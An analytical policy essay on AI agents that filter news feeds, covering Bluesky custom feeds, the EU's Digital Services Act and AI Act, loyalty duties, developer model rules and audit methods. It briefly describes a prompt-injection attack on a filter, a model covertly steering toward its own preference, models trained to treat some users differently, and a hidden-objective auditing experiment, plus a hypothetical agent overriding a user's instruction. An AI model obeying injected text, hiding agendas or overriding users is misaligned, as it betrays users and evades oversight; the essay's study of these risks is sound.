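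Their version would keep a plain-language description of the user's preferences, which the user could read and edit. It would also record what it had shown, collect new material from around the web and rank it. The resident could ask for news of the strike from both sides, once a day and without insults. If the agent then showed three posts from the same activist, the resident could ask why and correct it. A feed would have to infer these preferences from clicks, and people often click on things they wish they hadn't seen. In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), Lazar calls such agents "Attention Guardians".

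Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about data in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*. Amazon has records of what people buy and YouTube has records of what they watch, but only users can combine these records with each other and with what they do offline. The researchers tested this with 15 people who had downloaded their records from several companies. When an agent chose videos using only a person's YouTube history, the person wanted to watch 53.3% of them. With records from Google, Amazon and X added, this rose to 61.6%. The gain came mostly from suggestions outside the person's usual viewing, where the share people wanted to watch rose from 45.3% to 58.3%.

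In a second test, the agent had to pick out people's later Amazon purchases from a list that also contained 40 other products. It ranked at least one of these purchases in its top five 86.6% of the time with Amazon data alone, and 90% of the time with Google data added. The results are promising, but the sample was tiny. Neither test covered news, and the second rewarded the agent for predicting behaviour, which is what Lazar and colleagues criticise feeds for doing.

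Unlike a filter that only reorders a feed, an agent can also find items that the platform did not offer. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) uses the related items that many sites show on each page. The agent looks at the list a site has recommended, opens the page of the item that seems most likely to lead to useful items, and adds that page's recommendations to its list. After eight of these steps, it picks the ten items that best meet the user's request.

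Sato tested the agent on recommenders built from real data about films, music and household goods. One request was for five films from before 1990 and five from later. The original recommender never managed this, but the agent did 68% of the time, even though Sato had removed the release dates from the titles. For a mix of cheap and expensive household goods, the agent raised the success rate from 16% to 64%. Sato suggests that people could use the same method to balance the politics of their news, but hasn't tested that. People are also less likely to agree on a news story's political lean than on a film's release date.

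### What happened on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network with about 45 million users that is similar to X, has offered something close to middleware since 2023. Anyone can build a "custom feed", a rule for selecting and ordering posts, and anyone else can use it. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them and two developers of the tools they use.

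Almost 42,000 people had built at least one feed on Bluesky, but few of the feeds found a large audience. Bluesky doesn't publish subscriber numbers, so the researchers counted the people who had liked each feed. About 44% of the feeds had no likes, the median among the rest was three, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

Most feeds are also simple, typically collecting every post that contains certain words or hashtags. Their makers rely on a few free tools, one of which hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. Only three of the 24 makers had built their own systems. Some makers did not fully understand their own filtering rules and were afraid to change them.

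Some of the makers saw their work as providing a service, such as a stream of good journalism, and mostly left it alone once it worked. Others saw it as looking after a community of illustrators, gamers or scientists, where they welcomed newcomers and dealt with spam. One compared the job to being a librarian who makes sure people put the books back and don't yell. Most plans for AI filters don't include this kind of care, and treat a feed as something one person reads alone.

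Nearly all of this work is unpaid, and Keller's question about who gets paid still has no good answer. The maker of one of the largest news feeds earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year from advertisements and gave about half away. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds had around 150 sponsors, but their donations no longer covered the cost of the servers.

Bluesky kept important advantages over outside feed makers. Its Discover feed could learn from clicks and views that they couldn't see, though the company has begun to share some of this data. The makers also complained that new users hardly ever learn that custom feeds exist. As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their study, a personalised "For You" feed built by an outsider became the most liked custom feed on the network. Bluesky's openness therefore gave users a real alternative, but the one they liked most resembled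 the feeds that middleware was supposed to replace.

### Whether people would choose a better filter

That result bears on the most common objection to middleware, that people will choose filters that agree with them. Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute, in presenting a report that supports middleware, concedes that middleware could make echo chambers worse. Fukuyama also accepts that it might deepen polarisation for some people.

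Lazar and colleagues think the worry that people will use agents to shut out opposing views is exaggerated, because people can already do this and most don't. Users can also instruct an agent to include a range of opinions. But they would have to want that and make the effort to ask, and Lazar and colleagues note that only a small minority use the controls that platforms already provide. To address the problem of effort, the researchers say only that designers must find a good balance between asking users questions and leaving them alone.

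The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives some idea of which filters people would keep. Participants who were shown added news became less polarised but reported worse experiences, so they might well have switched it off if given the choice. Moving toxic posts down had a similar benefit with no clear drawback, so people seem more likely to keep it. A filter that favours views the user already holds might also do less damage than critics fear, since showing Facebook users fewer like-minded sources did not make them less polarised.

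None of these studies let people choose among several filters and then measured their opinions. A researcher could do this with the existing extension by letting half the participants choose a filter from a menu and randomly assigning the other half a filter from the same menu. If polarisation fell only in the assigned group, middleware might still be worth having because it gives people a choice, but it would be a poor way to reduce polarisation.

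### Whether platforms would allow it

A platform can redesign its pages to break an extension, limit automated access or ban accounts that use an agent. *Frontier AI Ethics* expects the major platforms to restrict agents and suggests networks with open technical standards, such as Mastodon, as an alternative because outside software can read posts there freely. This alternative is limited because most people use other networks.

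Lazar and colleagues hope agents will weaken platforms' power over their users. If an agent can follow a person's friends across several networks and combine their posts, the person has less reason to stay on any one of them. They also expect regulators to support competition. But they acknowledge that technology companies could use agents to control people's lives in more detail. Meta now makes both Instagram's feed and Muse, an agent that could filter it, and has little reason to let Muse steer people away from Instagram.

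### Privacy

A filter needs a lot of information about its user to work well. Wang and colleagues concede that their approach could be worse for privacy than the present situation, because a single AI provider might see someone's searches, purchases and viewing together, while each platform sees only a part. They respond that people will increasingly run models on their own devices and use secure servers for larger jobs. In their test, participants kept the raw files on their computers and removed identifying details, but Anthropic's models processed the redacted data.

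Keller's point about friends is harder to address. The resident can agree to let a filter read everything, but the resident's brother, who may have written a post for thirty friends, never agreed to let the filter read it. Fukuyama accepts that this is a particular problem on Facebook, and less of one on Twitter, where most posts are public. Running the model on the resident's own device would help, since the brother's post would at least not go to another company.

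Instructions hidden in text on the open web can also hijack an agent that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. For example, someone could add text to a post about the strike telling any AI filter to rank it first. Lazar and colleagues say that no current system is immune and that a hijacked agent with a detailed profile of its user could be a potent tool for manipulation. They consider the threat serious but not clearly worse than the status quo, and expect security research to reduce it. That comparison is hard to assess until many people use such agents.

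### The filter's maker as gatekeeper

Whoever builds a user-side filter takes over some of the platform's power to decide what the user sees. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Google's Jigsaw unit supplied the bridging scores and helped fund the experiment. The researchers used OpenAI's models to assess whether Republicans and Democrats would both value a post, but did not systematically validate those assessments. The method for challenging stereotypes excluded posts with strongly partisan framing on either side. That may be a sensible way to reduce hostility, but someone with unpopular views could reasonably object.

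Such judgements can go wrong without users noticing. The researchers had planned to reward nuance, but their classifier mostly rewarded long comments, so they dropped it. The model behind a filter may also favour its own opinions. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a model argued flawlessly for the user's preferred option when asked to, but argued for its own preference when the user wanted help deciding. Auditors who only asked the model to argue each side would have missed this.

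People who make filters by hand also make choices that others can dispute. One of the Bluesky makers, who runs an academic feed, allows posts about Israel bombing hospitals because they are medically relevant, although some users might take offence. Users who disagree can read another feed or build their own. This competition between feeds is the main reply to the gatekeeper objection, and it works best when people can tell what a filter is doing. A feed that collects every post with the word "gardening" is crude, but anyone who knows the rule can predict what it will show. A language model can follow a much subtler request, but its user has to trust it more.

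Lazar and colleagues answer that users can ask an agent why it chose something and edit its profile of them. They admit that a model's stated reasoning does not always match what it did. A more reliable check would be to run two filters with the same instructions on the same posts and list what each left out. On Bluesky, where posts are public, an outsider could do this without asking the company for access.

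## Legal duties, company rules and outside audits

Suppose the resident's agent prepares a news briefing each morning, and it stops including articles that present the train drivers' side. Everything it writes is still accurate, and the links work. The company may have told the agent to favour the railway. The agent may have learned in training that people like the resident react more warmly to briefings that leave out the union. Or the newspapers that interview drivers may block AI companies' software. The rules that could apply to this agent cover different causes, and lawmakers wrote most of them for other products.

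### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law from 2022, covers social networks, marketplaces, search engines and other online intermediaries. Its strictest duties apply to services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". It was the first generative AI service to come under these duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. After that, a breach could cost it up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

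It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The 159.1 million EU users that OpenAI reported are users of ChatGPT's search function. In *Between search and platform*, published before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT combines a search engine with features of a platform. They cite an estimate that it searches the web for 46% of prompts, and it usually determines automatically when to search. A user could therefore move in and out of the regulated part several times in one conversation without noticing. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) gives the example of a local election. The DSA should now cover a request to name the candidates, but it may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

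In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think OpenAI's duty to assess risks could extend beyond search. A designated company must assess risks from its service and "related systems", which they think could include the chat function. Before the Commission adopted the search label, the legal scholar Joan Barata objected to it in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*. He argued that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that helping someone search is different from delivering an elaborate answer based on a search.

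A morning briefing draws on web searches, but the DSA defines a search engine as a service that responds to a user's query, and the resident typed nothing that morning. A standing request for news might count as a query. If it doesn't, the briefing could fall outside the search rules, even though it is the most search-like thing the agent does. The designation also doesn't extend to other companies' agents, such as Muse.

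### What the DSA requires, and of whom

The DSA duty that sounds most useful, Article 27, may not apply to ChatGPT. It requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. Both Article 27 and the DSA's ban on interfaces that manipulate users address platforms and do not mention search engines. Even if Article 27 did apply, OpenAI could truthfully list relevance, freshness and reliability as its main criteria, which would not help the resident find out about the missing articles.

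Article 38 does cover very large search engines. Those that use recommender systems must offer at least one version that is not based on profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's interests or behaviour. EDRi's *DSA complaint Youtube* (2026), from a European digital rights group, explains that neither the content of such a version nor its order may depend on profiling. The resident could therefore get a briefing that ignores memory and email. This would restore the drivers' side if the agent had left it out because of something it remembered about the resident, but not if everyone's briefing left it out. Lawyers could also dispute whether an assistant that picks sources for a written answer is "recommending" them.

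The broadest duty is risk assessment. OpenAI must examine at least once a year whether ChatGPT could harm elections, public debate, media pluralism or people's mental wellbeing, among other things. It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and it must take reasonable steps to reduce them. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. The duty could apply under any of the three explanations for the one-sided briefing, because it covers effects whether or not anyone intended them. But the risk has to be "systemic", and one-sided coverage of a single city's train strike might not qualify. OpenAI also opened Dots to European users about a month before these duties begin, so it did not have to assess the agents under the DSA first.

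OpenAI writes its own risk assessment and pays independent auditors to check its compliance every year. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, companies must release the assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the auditors' report, though they may remove confidential information. On that timetable, OpenAI might not release the first set of these documents for ChatGPT until early 2028.

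### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, bans some kinds of manipulation outright. The ban has applied since February 2025 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A system breaks it only if all of these are true:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
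- these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- people therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- the result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm

The ban can apply even if a company did not mean to cause harm. The Commission's guidelines on the ban also allow for the possibility that a system learns manipulative techniques in training, for instance because human feedback rewarded them. So the ban could apply to an agent that learned to hide the union's case, as well as to one whose operator told it to. The argument for applying it to blocked newspapers would be much weaker, because no one is using such a technique on the resident.

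The later conditions are the hardest to meet. The ban requires an effect on a decision, so it would not be enough for the briefings to make the resident less sympathetic to the drivers. The resident might vote differently as a result, but a regulator would still have to show that one changed vote was a significant harm. The Act also covers harm to groups, so a slant that reached millions of voters before an election would make a stronger case. The covert assistant in the universal basic income trial barely changed opinions and would probably fall well short of the ban's conditions.

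### American law

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for handling talk of suicide and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

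Since November 2025, New York has required AI companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is more relevant to filtering, because it requires the chatbots to label advertisements and restricts ad targeting based on what users tell them.

The resident's agent might count as a companion under California's SB 243 if it is conversational enough and remembers enough, although the law exempts bots used only for certain purposes, including productivity. If it did count, it would have to disclose that it is an AI, but it could still leave the drivers out of every briefing, because the law has no rule about how news is selected.

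A federal order from July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy language models only if they are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results.

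The order applies only to what the government buys, so it would not protect the resident at home. A civil servant who got the same briefing at work would have some protection if the developer had slanted it deliberately, but little if the slant came from newspapers being blocked. The order is a questionable model for a wider law because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its definition of neutrality takes a position in a political dispute.

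A general American law requiring balanced briefings would face a constitutional problem. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choice and arrangement of other people's posts can be protected speech. The Court did not rule on AI assistants or decide how far this protection extends to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

### A duty of loyalty

In 2016 Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a way around that problem. He argued that some online companies should be "information fiduciaries", which owe their users loyalty as doctors and lawyers do their clients. Doctors and lawyers have this duty because clients depend on them, can't easily check their work and tell them private things, and Balkin argued that some online companies are in a similar position. Punishing a lawyer for self-serving advice doesn't violate free speech.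 As an example of such advice from an online company, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain described a map service that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid, while presenting the route as the best one.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their rule would forbid companies to design products or use data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. It would cover personalisation and attempts to influence people, as well as data collection. A company would clearly breach it by selling the railway company a place in the resident's briefing without disclosing the sale.

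Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the best-known objection to a duty of loyalty to users in 2019. A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and a company funded by advertising profits from the behaviour that a duty of loyalty would restrict. The objection applies more strongly to Meta's feeds than to an agent that people pay for. But OpenAI now sells both subscriptions and advertising, so paying for an agent does not guarantee that its maker has no conflicting interest.

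The idea is more natural for agents, since their purpose is to act for someone. Loyal Agents, a project of Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, works on technical and legal standards for agents that put the consumer first. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose "agent advocates", which have a similar aim but put more weight on the user's control.

Loyalty is harder to define when a user's wishes and welfare conflict than when a company profits at the user's expense. Suppose the resident, still angry after the argument with the brother who drives trains, tells the agent to stop sending anything from the union. An agent loyal to the resident's wishes would comply, but one loyal to the resident's welfare might still send one article a day, on the grounds that the resident will want to make up with the brother and ought to understand why he is on strike. The first agent resembles the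 sycophantic assistants that people rate highly, but the second disregards an adult's clear instruction because of its own view of what is good for them.

Richards and Hartzog's "best interests" standard favours welfare, at least as worded. A narrower duty would avoid much of the conflict by forbidding secret departures from the user's instructions and any undisclosed benefit to the company. The agent could then follow the resident's request and note that it had left out six articles. This duty would offer less protection against accidents. If newspapers block the agent's software, nobody has been disloyal to the resident, though a separate duty of care might require the company to look for such gaps and tell the user about them.

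### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers have already written rules about much of this. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and Anthropic published a new version of its equivalent, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. The table paraphrases the relevant rules for models from both documents.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
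| Hidden agendas | Never steer users towards an agenda of the model's own, including by leaving out viewpoints | Have no hidden agendas, and influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument |
| Political balance | Be objective by default; operators may restrict topics but should not order biased answers that pose as neutral | Be fair to people across the spectrum and don't volunteer opinions on divisive issues; operators can change some defaults |
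| Dependence | Support people's ties to others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, and care whether they have other support |

OpenAI's rule on agendas fits the briefing almost exactly, since it counts selectively omitting viewpoints as steering. Anthropic's rule is more general, but an agent that hid the drivers' case to change the resident's mind would break it too. The two companies differ more on dependence. Anthropic's test depends on what the person would endorse on reflection, and somebody has to guess what that is, just as they would have to guess what loyalty to someone's welfare requires.

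Neither document can prevent a gap that the model hasn't detected. If a search returns no articles from the union's side, the model may summarise the results accurately and still omit the union's view. The companies can also rewrite their rules at any time, and the documents give the resident no obvious right to sue. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that promised balanced briefings and secretly slanted them would risk legal action.

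To measure political balance, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, wording the questions on each topic with different slants. A model grades the answers for faults such as covering only one side or echoing the user's anger. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. The test excluded web search because search uses separate systems to find and choose sources, so the results are very weak evidence about the balance of a briefing.

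Anthropic tests models for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposing political positions. It checks whether the model helps both sides equally, acknowledges opposing views and refuses one side more often. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and Grok 4 at 96%. A Claude model did the grading, but Anthropic released the test so that others could repeat it. The test grades only finished answers, so it would not detect articles that an agent read and left out.

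OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In difficult test conversations, its updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines on emotional reliance 97% of the time, up from 50%. Anthropic has relied more on classifying real conversations, as in its studies of personal guidance and of conversations that could distort people's judgement. Both approaches measure the model's behaviour better than its effects on users, because the companies rarely see the rest of a user's life.

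### How outsiders audit an assistant

In the simplest audit, which uses paired questions, an auditor asks a question twice with one detail changed and checks whether the answers differ more than they would if the question were repeated unchanged. To test the briefing agent, an auditor could give it twenty articles about a strike, then the same twenty with the union's arguments attributed to the company and the company's to the union. If the agent dropped whatever came from the union both times, its selection would depend more on the speaker than on the argument. This method isolates causes well, but it tests a model in artificial conditions, often without the memory or search tools that customers have.

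Test accounts are more realistic. The auditor opens accounts for invented people, gives each a history and records what the product shows them. This works acceptably for a feed, where a few days of clicking may be enough to establish an interest. An assistant's memory is harder to fake. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that ChatGPT sometimes saved nothing from a series of political messages, and a plausible agent account would also need years of email. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person allow more than a million combinations, too many for an auditor to test. If an agent treated only 2% of its users differently, as models in one training experiment learned to do, a hundred realistic test accounts would include two such users on average, and there would be about a 13% chance that they included none.

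Auditors can instead ask real people to donate their histories, or to let software ask questions from their accounts, as the Princeton researchers did before the midterm elections. This captures the memories an assistant has stored about real users, but volunteers may not be typical, and their histories also contain messages from people who never agreed to take part. A donated briefing also shows only what the agent included, not what it left out.

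An example with invented numbers illustrates why the rejected articles matter. Suppose twenty suitable articles appear each morning, half of them putting the drivers' case, and the agent picks four. If it picked at random, it would leave the drivers' side out completely about 4% of the time:

210 one-sided sets ÷ 4,845 possible sets = 0.043

One such briefing therefore proves little, since about seven of 160 volunteers would get one by chance on any given morning. The same person would get five in a row by chance only about once in 6.5 million cases. If someone kept a list of all twenty articles each day, an auditor could be nearly certain within a week that chance was not the only cause. The list would also help find the cause. If the union's articles never reached the agent, the search or the publishers' blocking would be responsible. If they did reach it, the auditor could have the agent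 choose again without the memory, and then without the system prompt.

The DSA gives researchers two ways to get data, and only one is likely to help here. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface, but only the resident can see their briefing. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks or check a company's efforts to reduce them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit, is using this second route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Vetted researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for anonymised records of which pages ChatGPT retrieved and which it cited, if OpenAI keeps them.

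An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 suggests that this kind of access makes a large difference. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but most outside auditors of assistants have only the fourth team's level of access.

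### Warnings and AI literacy training

People could also protect themselves if they knew what to look out for. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of a few sentences on 3,208 Americans. It explained that a language model can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked to a model instructed to change their minds. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5.

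The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by an estimated 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), but the average reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Some people in the second study also learned which way the model would argue, but this made no significant difference. The general warning alone had a clear effect in the first study (p = 0.001), but its effect in the second was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

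Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which is encouraging but doesn't show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Every model in the experiments was used to persuade, so the warning might equally have reduced the influence of a model correcting a false belief. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, and the researchers did not test whether it would still work a month later.

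In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict words, imitate sample answers and choose the replies that would earn a higher reward. The 274 participants either did the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI, then interacted with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without giving a reason, or recommended hotels. Those who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If half of the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

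The hotel test is the closest to filtering, because the agent steered people by marking certain hotels as "Featured" instead of arguing with them. Fewer people chose the promoted hotel after the tutorial, but with around 45 people in each group, the researchers could not establish an effect for hotels alone. People who had done the tutorial spent about a third longer with the hotel agent and rated it as more ethical than the video group did. They may have looked more closely at the options without becoming suspicious of the agent that arranged them.

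Users can see a "Featured" label, but the resident's briefing omits the drivers' case with no label to notice and no argument to resist. A warning might prompt the resident to ask the agent for the union's side or to read a newspaper as well, and either could supply the missing information. But the resident would have to remember to do this on an ordinary morning, when the briefing looked complete.
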